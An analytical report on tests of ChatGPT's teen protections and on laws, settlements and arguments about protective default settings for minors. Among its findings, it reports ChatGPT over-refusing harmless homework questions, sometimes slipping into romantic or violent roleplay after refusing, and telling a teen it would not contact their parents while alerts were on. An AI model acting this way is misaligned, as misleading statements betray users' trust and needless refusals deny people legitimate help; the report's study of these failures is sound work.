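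The two alerts were less useful than they could have been. Neither included the time of the conversation, and OpenAI sent no more when the testers kept raising the same topics, so a parent who received one couldn't tell whether the danger had passed or was growing.

The complete absence of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying, and the two sides explain it differently. The Youth AI Safety Institute infers that alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework would be no better protected in a first crisis than someone with a new account.

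OpenAI responded that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News. The company told Tech Times UK that it checks a parent's identity before linking accounts, to avoid connecting a teen to the wrong adult, and that this can take several hours. For linked accounts, it has committed to sending alerts in under an hour.

Both explanations fit most of the evidence, because the accounts that produced alerts had long histories and had presumably also been linked for weeks. The best evidence would come from new accounts that had been linked for longer than the roughly three hours OpenAI says alerts require. The institute says it had some of these and that none produced an alert, but it doesn't say how many it had. If alerts worked half the time, there would be a 25% chance of getting none from two such accounts, but less than a 2% chance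 of getting none from six.

Even if OpenAI is right, the delay matters because a parent may well link accounts on the evening they become worried. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after reviewing the institute's draft. By comparison, in the institute's tests of AI mental health apps made for teenagers, similar messages led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

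An alert also has to reach someone who will help. The suicidal 14-year-old in the tests had an abusive father, and alerting the father might have made things worse. For a teenager in that position, what ChatGPT says may matter more than any alert.

### Crisis referrals before and after the launch

OpenAI's objection about linking doesn't apply to ChatGPT's replies to teenagers in crisis, because the teen version doesn't depend on a linked parent. Before the tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The Youth AI Safety Institute counted a hotline, a specific medical or mental health professional, or a general medical resource as a crisis resource. Its testers ran the prompts on 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch.

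| What the reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT gave no crisis resource in 26% of the cases that called for one (the institute's "more than one in four"), compared with 23% before. The difference is about six prompts, too few to show that the teen version made things worse.

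The misses are also less serious than they sound, because the institute didn't count advice to talk to a trusted adult as a crisis resource. Since 94% of the replies gave that advice, replies that included it must account for at least 20 of the 26 percentage points of misses. Advice to tell their mother that night may be better than a phone number for a teenager with supportive parents, but it is much worse advice for one whose parent is the problem.

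The ten-point fall in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss, and the changes varied greatly by topic. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. For suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, though 88% of those replies gave some resource both times. That is below the institute's standard of 95%, which ChatGPT also missed on eating disorders and on psychosis and mania.

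ChatGPT's replies became shorter but harder to read. On matched prompts, the average reading level rose from about eighth grade to nearly tenth. On the prompts that called for a resource, the share of replies with urgent wording, such as "right now" or "call 911", fell from 88% to 78%. Before the launch, 28% of replies to these prompts ended with a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, compared with 2% afterwards.

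More referrals aren't always better, because teenagers who keep getting unnecessary ones may stop reading them. The psychiatrists thought none of the 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one for 27 of them. The clinicians who reviewed the replies judged much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before the launch.

The institute can't say how much of any change came from the teen version, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. The institute also didn't measure how often its scorers agreed.

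OpenAI disputes the results on referrals. Fried reports, without giving figures, that the company's larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the same period. That number could rise even if the share of real crises that led to a hotline fell, because more teenagers used ChatGPT or because it gave more unnecessary referrals. If OpenAI published that share, it would be better evidence than 201 scripted prompts, because the company's records cover real conversations.

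### Which protections held

The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s, the worst rating on its five-level scale. The rating depends on how severe and how likely each harm is. A few serious failures can therefore outweigh many successes, so the rating doesn't mean most of the protections failed.

| Protection | Which teenagers get it | Result after the launch |
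|---|---|---|
| No sexual or romantic roleplay | All whom OpenAI recognises as teens | Refused direct requests, but sometimes played a partner when the tester only implied a relationship |
| No help with self-harm or disordered eating | All whom OpenAI recognises as teens | Generally held |
| No violent roleplay | All whom OpenAI recognises as teens | Sometimes refused, then continued the scene |
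| No claims to feelings | All whom OpenAI recognises as teens | Still described preferences and fears, much as before the launch |
| Reminders to take breaks | All whom OpenAI recognises as teens | Appeared twice in nearly 2,000 prompts |
| Quiet hours | Those with a schedule set | Blocked ChatGPT, but a teen could get around them |
| Study hours | Those with a schedule set | Teens could easily leave study mode |

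The strongest protections are therefore among those that reach the most teenagers. The teen version refuses sexual roleplay and help with self-harm by default, so parents don't have to do anything. These refusals don't protect a teenager whom OpenAI mistakes for an adult, and nobody has published how reliable they are in real conversations. But because they cover nearly all the teenagers OpenAI recognises, even imperfect refusals probably protect far more of them than a perfect alert that few families can receive.

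The results for study hours partly reflect a disagreement about what the setting is for. OpenAI told Fried that it had consulted teenagers and education experts and deliberately let teens leave study mode. That is reasonable for a teaching aid, as long as parents know that the schedule doesn't keep teens in study mode. The weak effect of the homework reminders is harder to defend. With study mode off, ChatGPT showed a reminder in 91% of the tests but still completed all 80 assignments, compared with about 80% of assignments before the launch.

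A parent who schedules quiet hours presumably expects ChatGPT to be unavailable, so a way around them is a fault in a sense that leaving study mode isn't. A teen can also escape both schedules, and the alerts, by unlinking their account from a parent's.

The institute showed OpenAI a draft before publication so the company could point out factual errors. Its funding from AI companies would, if anything, tempt it to be lenient, though it says it has complete editorial independence. But Common Sense Media's campaign to keep teenagers off ChatGPT for now gives it a reason to emphasise failures. The raw counts, such as two alerts in 450 prompts, are more useful than the rating because readers can judge them for themselves.

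### Earlier tests of the parental controls

The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) found weak age checks and slow safeguards when it tested ChatGPT's first parental controls in November 2025. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* also reports exposure to risky content and purchases made within chats. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026) quotes FOSI's conclusion that the protections were "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content."

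The first criticism is now largely out of date for content safeguards, which no longer require a linked account. But quiet hours are still optional, and alerts still require linking.

FOSI's results on risky content are probably out of date, but some of its other findings may still apply. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI warns parents that changes to the controls may not take effect immediately and that some apply only to new conversations. In 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute saw no advertisements on 13-year-olds' free accounts, but ChatGPT often recommended products to them, with prices and links to buy.

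OpenAI joined FOSI as a member company in June 2026, seven months after the test (Family Online Safety Institute, 2026). The membership is therefore unlikely to have softened FOSI's criticism, but it could be a conflict of interest if FOSI tests ChatGPT again.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) at the University of Texas tested alerts for a wider range of dangers, using a child's account linked to a parent's email address. Conversations about physical harm, pornography and health sometimes produced alerts, most often for physical harm, but those about fraud, hate speech, malware and privacy violations never did.

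The researchers recommend alerts for more of these topics, or at least letting parents choose. However, OpenAI had promised alerts only for serious dangers such as self-harm, so the system was working as designed when it sent none about malware. More alerts would give teenagers less privacy, and parents who get too many may start to ignore them.

Ersoz and colleagues also found that ChatGPT often refused harmless questions, such as anatomy homework or how to avoid being hacked, and that parents were not notified of these refusals. A filter that blocks too much can therefore look reliable to a parent while making ChatGPT less useful to the child. Families who find it too restrictive have a reason to unlink their accounts or use another chatbot, which leaves fewer children covered by the filter.

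Reliability can also decline as a conversation gets longer. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that chatbots often responded well to clear signs of a mental health problem in short exchanges, but much worse in long conversations. Those tests used older models, but if the pattern persists in newer ones, an average over many short tests would overstate how well a chatbot protects teenagers who talk to it for hours.

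### Do parents supervise less once a control is on?

The Youth AI Safety Institute warns that ChatGPT for Teens could give parents false confidence, and Ersoz and colleagues warn of an exaggerated sense of security. Their tests show that parents could be wrong to rely on some of the controls, but neither group measured whether parents supervise their children less after turning them on. Linking accounts could lead to more supervision, since it gives a parent and teen an occasion to talk about how the teen uses ChatGPT.

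False reassurance could outweigh the benefit of alerts if they catch too few crises. Suppose parents would notice 30% of their teenagers' crises on their own, but relax after turning on alerts and notice only 15%. If the alerts independently catch 40% of crises, parents learn of 49% in total, more than they would without alerts. If the alerts catch only 10%, parents learn of about 24%, fewer than they would without alerts. The break-even point is about 18%. The tests of ChatGPT don't show whether its alerts catch more or less than that, especially for a teenager's first crisis.

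Alerts are more likely than quiet hours to reassure parents falsely. A parent may notice a teen using ChatGPT at midnight if quiet hours fail, but when an alert fails, the parent hears nothing, just as they would if the teen were fine. If 20 in every 1,000 teenagers have a crisis in a given month and alerts catch 40% of those crises, about 12 in every 1,000 families who hear nothing still have a teenager in crisis. A month without an alert should therefore reassure parents a little, but not nearly enough for them to stop paying attention.

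Teenagers can be misled too. In one of the institute's tests, ChatGPT told a teenager on a linked account that it wouldn't contact their parents, even though alerts were on. A teen who confided in it because of that promise could feel betrayed if an alert then went out, and might hide the next crisis from both the chatbot and their parents.

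## What do laws and settlements require of default settings?

In August 2026, Meta agreed with most American states to give teenagers' Instagram and Facebook accounts a default two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift. Earlier that month, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to lock several default settings for minors and to keep its chatbots from having romantic conversations with them.

Rules like these mainly increase the number of users a protection covers and do much less to specify how well it must work. Lawmakers wrote most of them for social media or for data collection in general, but several also apply to AI chatbots. None seems to require AI companies to publish how many users have a safety setting on.

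| Rule | Required default | Who can change it | Does it cover AI chatbots? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 25 | Only the data needed for each purpose | The user | Yes | In force |
| UK children's code | High privacy | The child | Yes, if children are likely to use them | In force |
| European Commission guidelines on minors | Private accounts, with many features off | The minor, within limits | Those built into online platforms | Published in 2025, not binding |
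| California SB 976 | One hour a day of personalised feeds, private accounts | A parent | Mostly not | Partly in force |
| California design code | High privacy | Not specified | Yes, if children are likely to use them | Privacy default in force, other parts blocked |
| California SB 243 | A reminder every three hours | Not specified | Yes, companion chatbots | In force |

### European rules on defaults

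The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Under Article 25, companies must by default process "only personal data which are necessary for each specific purpose", as GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* sets out. The rule covers how much data a company collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can see them. For example, a chatbot company couldn't make everyone's conversations public and leave users to hide them.

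However, companies have a lot of freedom in how they define a "purpose". A company that stores chats so that users can reread them doesn't need to record users' locations, so location tracking should be off by default. But if the company names model training as a separate purpose and has a lawful basis for it, it can argue that the chats are necessary for that purpose. Article 25 therefore doesn't clearly require the training setting to be off by default. ChatGPT's saved memories were reportedly off by default in the EU and on by default elsewhere, possibly in response to European privacy law.

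Britain kept Article 25 when it left the EU, and its data protection regulator has a stricter code for services that children are likely to use. Companies have had to follow this children's code since September 2021. Settings must start at "high privacy" unless the company can show a compelling reason for another default, and uses of a child's data that aren't essential to the service should stay off until the child turns them on. OpenAI's usual default for teenagers, which lets the company train on their chats, would need a strong justification under that standard.

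The code makes these protections opt-out. A child can loosen the settings, but the company shouldn't nudge them to do so. Breaking the code isn't an offence in itself, but the regulator must take the code into account when deciding whether a company has broken data protection law. The code deals mainly with personal data, so a chatbot could meet the high-privacy standard and still give a 13-year-old bad advice about dieting.

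The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain how platforms can meet their duty to protect minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Minors' accounts should be private by default, with autoplay, location sharing and push notifications off, and platforms shouldn't encourage minors to weaken these settings. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform has done enough.

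They also cover chatbots built into platforms, which shouldn't start automatically or be pushed on minors. This would make the chatbot itself opt-in, whereas most features on a linked ChatGPT teen account are on by default. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at a user's request. Meta AI inside Instagram is part of such a service, but a private conversation with ChatGPT fits the definition poorly.

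### California's laws on feeds, privacy and companion chatbots

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, restricts what it calls addictive feeds, which choose posts based on a user's past behaviour. A company may show such a feed to someone it knows is a minor only if a parent consents. According to PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose*, the law also requires settings that let parents limit a child's daily time on such a feed and switch the child to one that doesn't use the child's personal information. The time limit is one hour unless a verified parent changes it.

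The technology industry has fought California's law on addictive feeds in court since before it took effect. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, reports in *Judge Allows California Regulation of Addictive Feeds to Go Into Effect* that a judge let most of the law stand but blocked its limits on notifications and its disclosure duties. On 9 September 2025 a federal appeals court upheld key provisions, according to Hunton's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Addictive Social Media Feed Ban*. The court left the private-account default in place but blocked the default that hides like counts. In August 2026 Meta and TikTok lost a further challenge when a judge found that minors' feeds weren't protected speech.

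Most chatbots fall outside SB 976 because they write replies instead of recommending other people's posts. An AI app that also offered a personalised feed of users' videos might be covered.

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code covers chatbots more easily. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), it applies to online services "likely to be accessed by children" and counts everyone under 18 as a child. After years of litigation, an appeals court ruled on 12 March 2026 that several provisions could take effect. These include requirements to use high-privacy default settings and to estimate minors' ages, according to *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026), a law firm's alert.

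Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age Appropriate Design Code Are Effective* lists the provisions that remain blocked, including the limits on profiling children by default and the ban on dark patterns (designs that trick or pressure people into a choice). A company must therefore start a child's account on high privacy, but this law can't yet stop it from pestering the child to change the settings. American banks undermined the overdraft default in much the same way.

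California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. Customer service bots are exempt, but the definition is probably broad enough to include ChatGPT.

When the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default show a reminder at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. The reminder has to suggest a break and say that the chatbot isn't human. This is a weak protection, since a teenager who talks for two and a half hours may never see the reminder, and one who does can keep talking. The Youth AI Safety Institute's finding of only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts doesn't prove a breach, because the prompts may not have come from conversations long enough to require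 a reminder.

SB 243 also requires some protections that aren't settings and don't depend on a parent. The company must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services, and must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for users it knows are minors.

SB 976 and SB 243 impose fewer duties on a company that doesn't know a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason to avoid finding out. OpenAI's age prediction works against that incentive, since OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that a user was a teenager if its own software had identified them as one. From January 2027, SB 976 will require companies to assess whether users are minors, under regulations from the state's attorney general.

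### Meta's settlement with the states

On 26 August 2026, eight days after the Oakland trial began, Meta settled the states' claims without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years and to change Instagram and Facebook for users under 18.

Reports differ on how many states were involved. Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, counts only the states that had brought the federal case, but others joined the settlement. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists 51 attorneys general, representing 47 states (all but Florida, New Mexico and Texas), the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) gives the same breakdown. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's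 in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, say 52, one more than the official list.

The table shows the main settings for under-18s, as described by the California Attorney General and by EPIC.

| Protection | Initial state | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit | On | A parent |
| Block on use from midnight to 6 am | On | A parent |
| No notifications from 10 pm to 7 am or during school hours | On | Not specified |
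| Hidden like counts | On | Accounts differ |
| No cosmetic surgery filters | On | Nobody |
| Feed that isn't personalised | Off | The teen or a parent |
| Autoplay disabled | Off | The teen or a parent |

The California Attorney General calls the rule on like counts a ban, while EPIC says Meta must hide them by default. Unlike a ban, a default would let someone turn the counts back on.

The settlement's daily limit is much stronger than Take a Break, the reminder that fewer than 2% of teens used. Meta must cut teenagers off after two hours, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), whereas Instagram's existing 60-minute notice is only a suggestion to leave. The settlement also covers 16- and 17-year-olds, most of whom can currently change their Teen Account settings on their own.

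The settlement's rules for the feed are weaker. Teenagers who want posts in chronological order, or videos that don't play automatically, still have to change the setting themselves or have a parent do it. Judging by Instagram's earlier opt-in tools, few will, so the settlement limits how long teenagers can use the feed but leaves its most absorbing features on for nearly all of them.

Parents may also find the settings hard to unlock. Few have joined Instagram's supervision programme. If they still have to join it to approve changes, many limits will stay on because a parent never got round to joining, rather than because the family thought two hours was right.

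A judge approved the settlement the day it was announced, and it took effect on 27 August. Meta has six months to make the product changes, so some may not appear until late February 2027.

If other social media companies accept similar terms, the limits will become stricter, with the daily limit falling to one hour and the night block running from 10 pm to 7 am. Meta has publicly called on TikTok and YouTube to join. Making the stricter limits depend on other companies protects Meta from losing teenagers to rivals with looser rules, but it also makes teenagers' protection on Instagram depend partly on companies that weren't part of the case.

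EPIC calls the commitments an improvement but says most of them follow existing state laws and many overlap with Teen Accounts. This criticism is fair for the content settings, which Meta says it will maintain. It seems too harsh for the daily limit, because a teenager can ignore a reminder but not a cut-off.

Techdirt's *Meta’s $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026) argues that the settlement harms all users by building age checks into the platforms. Meta has to sort adults from teenagers to apply the limits, and it will make mistakes. An adult whom Meta took for a teenager could be locked out at midnight and have to prove their age to get back in. That is a bigger imposition than being given ChatGPT's teen version, which stays available.

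None of the terms that California's attorney general lists is specifically about AI chatbots. The time limit presumably covers conversations with Meta AI inside Instagram and Facebook, but a teenager who reached it could open ChatGPT instead.

The listed terms also don't require Meta to publish how many teenagers have each limit on. Meta must pay for an independent auditor, who will have wide access to information, report regularly and be able to raise concerns with the attorneys general. The auditor could presumably ask for these figures, but parents and researchers wouldn't necessarily see them.

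### The New Mexico order

New Mexico sued Meta separately, and on 6 August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the state's First Judicial District Court ruled that Instagram and Facebook were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community at large. The court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment* (2026) orders Meta to pay $567 million, on top of an earlier jury penalty of $375 million, and to change both platforms for five years. The changes apply only in New Mexico, where about 195,000 people aged 13 to 17 used Instagram each month in early 2024.

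Several of the protections are locked defaults, which a minor needs a parent's or guardian's permission to change. Teenagers' Instagram accounts must start private, their Facebook friends must by default be under 18, and like counts must start hidden. A legally independent minor can change the first two settings without permission. As in the settlement, the lock also applies to 16- and 17-year-olds.

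Other protections cannot be turned off. Meta may never recommend a minor's account to an adult the minor isn't connected to, and such adults may not message minors. Meta must also limit minors to 90 hours a month across the two platforms, and the order gives parents no power to raise that limit.

New Mexico's cap of 90 hours a month averages about three hours a day, roughly 30 hours a month more than the settlement's default allows. A teenager could also spend nine hours a day on Instagram for ten days before reaching the cap. The settlement is therefore stricter for most families, but New Mexico's cap is stricter for teenagers whose parents would lift any limit if asked.

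The order's rule on AI is also a ban. Meta must prevent minors from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and must prevent adults from using the chatbots to simulate such interactions with a minor. Meta had argued at trial that teenagers often get around its safety tools, yet it said it was surprised that they didn't use its chatbots as intended. Biedscheid concluded that misuse was to be expected.

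A ban avoids the problem of low uptake, but the chatbot still has to refuse reliably. In tests, ChatGPT for Teens didn't always refuse romantic roleplay. The New Mexico order doesn't specify what failure rate, if any, would be acceptable in Meta's chatbots, though it does require Meta's detection rate for new child abuse images to improve by at least 5% over the five years.

Biedscheid relied on defaults partly because they are easier to defend in court. Changing a default and requiring a parent's consent to undo it does not affect the posts themselves. He accepted that infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendation algorithms contribute to compulsive use but declined to restrict them. Restrictions might have violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, or Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. They would also have applied only to Meta, and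 teenagers could have moved to its competitors.

The appeals court blocked California's default on like counts, even though Biedscheid thought such counts had little to do with content. His order may face similar objections on appeal.

He also concluded that federal privacy law barred him from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children under 13, even to check their ages. But he did order Meta to treat anyone it believes to be under 18 as a minor until they prove otherwise, even if it can't estimate their exact age. In doubtful cases, the protective settings therefore apply first, and the user has to appeal to remove them.

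Meta said it would appeal. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. The company has no deadline for introducing the features (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The state's attorney general expects the appeal to take months or years, according to News From The States. New Mexico's teenagers may wait longer for required protections than teenagers in states that settled, unless Meta voluntarily applies the settlement's terms there.

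### Colorado's ban on a privacy default

A law can also forbid a protective default. Colorado lets people use a universal opt-out, a signal their browser sends to every website they visit. The site must then stop selling their data or using it for targeted advertising. Websites may sell people's data until the signal is on, so for most people this protection is opt-in.

Colorado's Rule 5.04 bars pre-installed software from sending the signal by default. The law requires the signal to reflect a person's "affirmative, freely given, and unambiguous choice", and under the rule, merely using the browser that came with a laptop doesn't count as one. Privacy-protective browsers that people install themselves may send the signal by default.

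Zimmeck (2026), in *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings*, traces the rule to the failure of Do Not Track, an earlier signal that asked websites not to track people across the web. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. The advertising industry told companies they needn't honour a signal that the user hadn't chosen. An editor of the standard wrote a change to Apache, a widely used web server program, that made it ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. Apache's developers reversed the change within weeks, but by then the signal had lost much of its authority.

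Do Not Track was voluntary, so advertisers could ignore it whatever its default. Colorado's signal is legally binding, so if the state required websites to honour signals that were on by default, the industry couldn't lawfully respond as it did in 2012.

Zimmeck argues that the default should depend on what the company has led customers to expect. Apple advertises its products as private, so a person who buys an iPhone has in a sense already chosen privacy, and Apple's browser, Safari, should be free to send the signal by default. He adds that leaving it off might count as deceiving customers, which federal law forbids. California is closer to his view, treating the use of a product designed for privacy as a choice.

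The claim about deception is the weaker part of his argument. Apple could avoid misleading anyone by asking about the signal when a customer first opens Safari, and Colorado's rule seems to allow that. Many people also get their iPhone from an employer or a parent, so they didn't choose it for its privacy.

His argument is stronger when he points out that most people never change their privacy settings. Colorado does not treat inaction as a choice in favour of privacy, but it lets companies sell the data of people who have done nothing. If inaction doesn't show what people want, it doesn't show that they accept the sale. Asking people to choose would treat both answers equally.

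Colorado's rule doesn't stop OpenAI or Anthropic from turning off training on customers' chats by default, because the signal concerns data sales and advertising, not a company's own use of those chats. But a lawmaker who applied the same reasoning to chatbots could end up forbidding that default, which protects most people.

### Must companies publish uptake?

SB 976 came closest to requiring companies to disclose uptake of safety settings. Social media companies would have had to publish each year how many minors used their service, how many had a parent's consent to a personalised feed, and how many had the law's parental controls on or off. Anyone could then have calculated uptake as a share of all minors on the service. A judge blocked this requirement on First Amendment grounds, and later rulings don't appear to have revived it. Even if they had, most chatbots would have been exempt.

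From July 2027, SB 243 requires companion chatbot companies to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The office will publish data from these reports. The data will be useful, but they won't cover safety settings, and a rise in referrals will be hard to interpret without knowing how many users were in crisis.

Every June and December, Meta must report on its compliance with each part of the New Mexico order and file the reports in the public court record. The order doesn't require Meta to report uptake rates, but the state could press for them because the court may hold a hearing on any part of a report. For the locked defaults, the most informative figures would be how many teenagers asked to change a setting and how many parents agreed.

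Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can also request data from very large platforms to study risks such as harm to minors. They could ask how many teenagers on Instagram have a given setting on, and perhaps how many use Meta AI. Researchers would have to apply and justify each request, and the law doesn't require a company to publish the figure for parents deciding whether to trust its controls.

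## Is opt-in safety meaningful for AI products?

Opt-in safety makes sense when people want different things and get a fair chance to choose. Many opt-in settings in AI products don't give people that chance, because most never see the option. But a company can't turn on every protection by default. For example, ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, which can alert a friend or relative that an adult user may be suicidal, doesn't work until the user has named someone.

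### The case for letting people choose

OpenAI's main argument for giving adults a choice is freedom. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) writes that people should be able to use ChatGPT as they want "within very broad bounds of safety". He says that by default the chatbot shouldn't explain how to commit suicide, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide.

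The right to choose is a good argument against locked defaults for adults, but it doesn't favour opt-in over opt-out. An adult who can turn a filter off with one click is as free as one who can turn it on. The two designs differ mainly in what happens to people who do nothing.

Another argument is that families differ. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, points out in an August letter to the US Senate that parents disagree about how much independence teenagers should have and expect different things of an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old. *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, notes that some parents want to be told only about something as serious as self-harm.

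Those differences matter for quiet hours and reading a teenager's messages, but they hardly matter for a filter that blocks sexual roleplay for young teenagers.

Filters can also block things people need. EFF warns that the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill before the Senate, could lead companies to close forums where people recovering from addiction help each other, for fear of being sued. A strict chatbot filter carries a similar risk. Altman wrote that OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with under-18s even in creative writing, so a 16-year-old writing about a friend's death might get a refusal.

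Making the filter opt-in wouldn't necessarily help teenagers who have nobody at home to ask about health or abuse. If parents control the setting, an abusive parent can keep the filter on whatever the default is. A filter that blocks sexual roleplay but allows questions about health and abuse would help these teenagers more.

OpenAI doesn't apply its argument about freedom to teenagers. Altman puts their safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, and in July 2026 OpenAI argued that teens should have access to AI but that this access must come with protections designed for them.

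The privacy argument is strongest where a protection works by monitoring. The CHATBOT Act (U.S. Senate, 2026), which four senators introduced in April, would require family accounts for children and a parent's verified consent for teenagers. According to EFF, companies would have to offer parents a "full record of the conversations and activity" of their teen. EFF's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026) warns that this record could be exposed in a family dispute or through a hacked account. Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* says the bill would also lock default settings at their most restrictive level.

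These are good reasons to keep transcripts opt-in, or not to offer them, but they apply much less to a filter that reports to nobody. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* questions whether safety and privacy have to conflict, and for some settings they don't. For example, turning off training on a teenager's chats improves privacy without making the teenager less safe.

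EFF, too, wants some protection that users don't have to opt into. It supports a law that limits what companies may do with everyone's chat logs, including training on them, and it objects to reserving that protection for minors. But it opposes restrictive defaults set by government, and the age checks that separate rules for minors require.

Supporters of opt-in can also argue that people understand a setting better if they chose it. A scheme at the University of Bristol casts some doubt on this. When students register, the university asks whether staff may contact a person of the student's choice if there are serious concerns about the student's mental health. HuffPost UK's *Bristol Uni Reveals 94% Of Students Sign Up To 'Mental Health Alerts'* reports that nearly all students agreed.

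For *Barriers to students opting-in to universities notifying emergency contacts*, Linton, Biddle and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,637 of the university's students in May 2019, months after registration. Of these, 54% weren't sure what they had chosen, 25% recalled opting in and 18% recalled not opting in. If only 6% of respondents had refused, that would be about 160 people, but 463 remembered refusing. Students who had refused may have been more willing to answer the survey, but some of the 463 were probably wrong about what they had chosen.

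People may understand a setting better if they sought it out, but merely answering a question about it doesn't seem to help much. A parent who goes looking for quiet hours will probably remember setting them up, while a box ticked in a long registration form is easy to forget.

### The case against relying on choice

The simplest objection to opt-in safety is that most people never choose whether to turn it on. Josh Golin runs Fairplay, one of the groups behind the 2025 tests of Instagram's teen protections. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), he says that parents overwhelmingly don't use oversight tools, partly because companies deliberately make them hard to find and use.

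He is right about use, at least on the social media apps that have disclosed figures. The evidence on motive is thinner. Instagram's leadership refused to turn on protections that hardly anyone was finding, but no comparable documents about OpenAI have come out. Difficulty may also matter less than he thinks, since few of the parents Ipsos surveyed blamed it. Engadget cites tests by the Cybersafety Research Center in which 51 of 86 safety features on four social media platforms either didn't work as described or were difficult to use. The tally doesn't show how many were difficult to use.

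A second objection is that people in distress may need a protection most when they are least able to decide about it. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the psychologist Jennifer Lockman says that people who are seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others. Such a person may refuse to name a contact because of this belief, which is also the reason they need one.

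The Bristol students' answers fit her description. Of the 320 who explained why they hadn't opted in, 53 said they didn't want their contact to worry, which was the most common reason, and 27 said they preferred to handle things themselves. Some refusals were probably sensible, since a parent can be the cause of a student's difficulties. The student could have named someone else, though.

*Notifying university students' emergency contacts in mental health emergencies* (2023) analyses a university's records of the choices 29,799 students made in 2020, when 91.2% opted in. Students with probable depression had 37% lower odds of opting in than other students, after adjusting for age, gender and other characteristics.

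The odds ratio of 0.63 makes the gap look larger than it is. If 92% of the other students opted in, their odds were 92 to 8, or 11.5. Multiplying by 0.63 gives about 7.2, which corresponds to 88%. Refusals therefore rise by half, from 8% to roughly 12%, among students the university particularly wants to reach. Even so, nearly nine in ten of them said yes. Depression is much broader than suicidal crisis, and people in a crisis may refuse far more often. The objection about distress is therefore a strong reason not to wait for a crisis before asking, but only a weak reason not to ask everybody in advance.

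Critics also object that opt-in tools move work from companies to families. Spark and Stitch Institute's *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls* (2025) welcomes the controls but says the industry has "outsourced" children's safety to their families. One parent told the institute that managing all the settings felt like a full-time job. An expert quoted by Consumer Reports said the controls left parents with the burden of setting or blocking things by hand.

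Suppose it takes a parent 15 minutes to set up the controls on one app, and a child uses six apps. The parent then spends an hour and a half on setup, and a million such families spend 1.5 million hours. The six companies that make the apps could achieve most of the same result by each changing one default.

Opt-in protections can fail even when diligent parents use them, because they may depend on ratings that someone else chose. The America First Policy Institute describes a Texas family that banned social media at home and used Apple's parental controls to block every app rated above 12+. Apple's store rated Character.AI 12+, so their autistic son was able to download it at 15. His mother sued Character.AI in December 2024.

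Parents may also see no reason to act. A background paper from the California State Assembly cites a 2023 Microsoft survey in which 74% of teenagers said they had experienced an online risk in the past year, while 62% of parents thought their child had.

OpenAI has partly answered this objection, since its content safeguards no longer depend on a parent. For the other controls, Golin proposes starting with the protective setting, such as a time limit, and letting parents change it.

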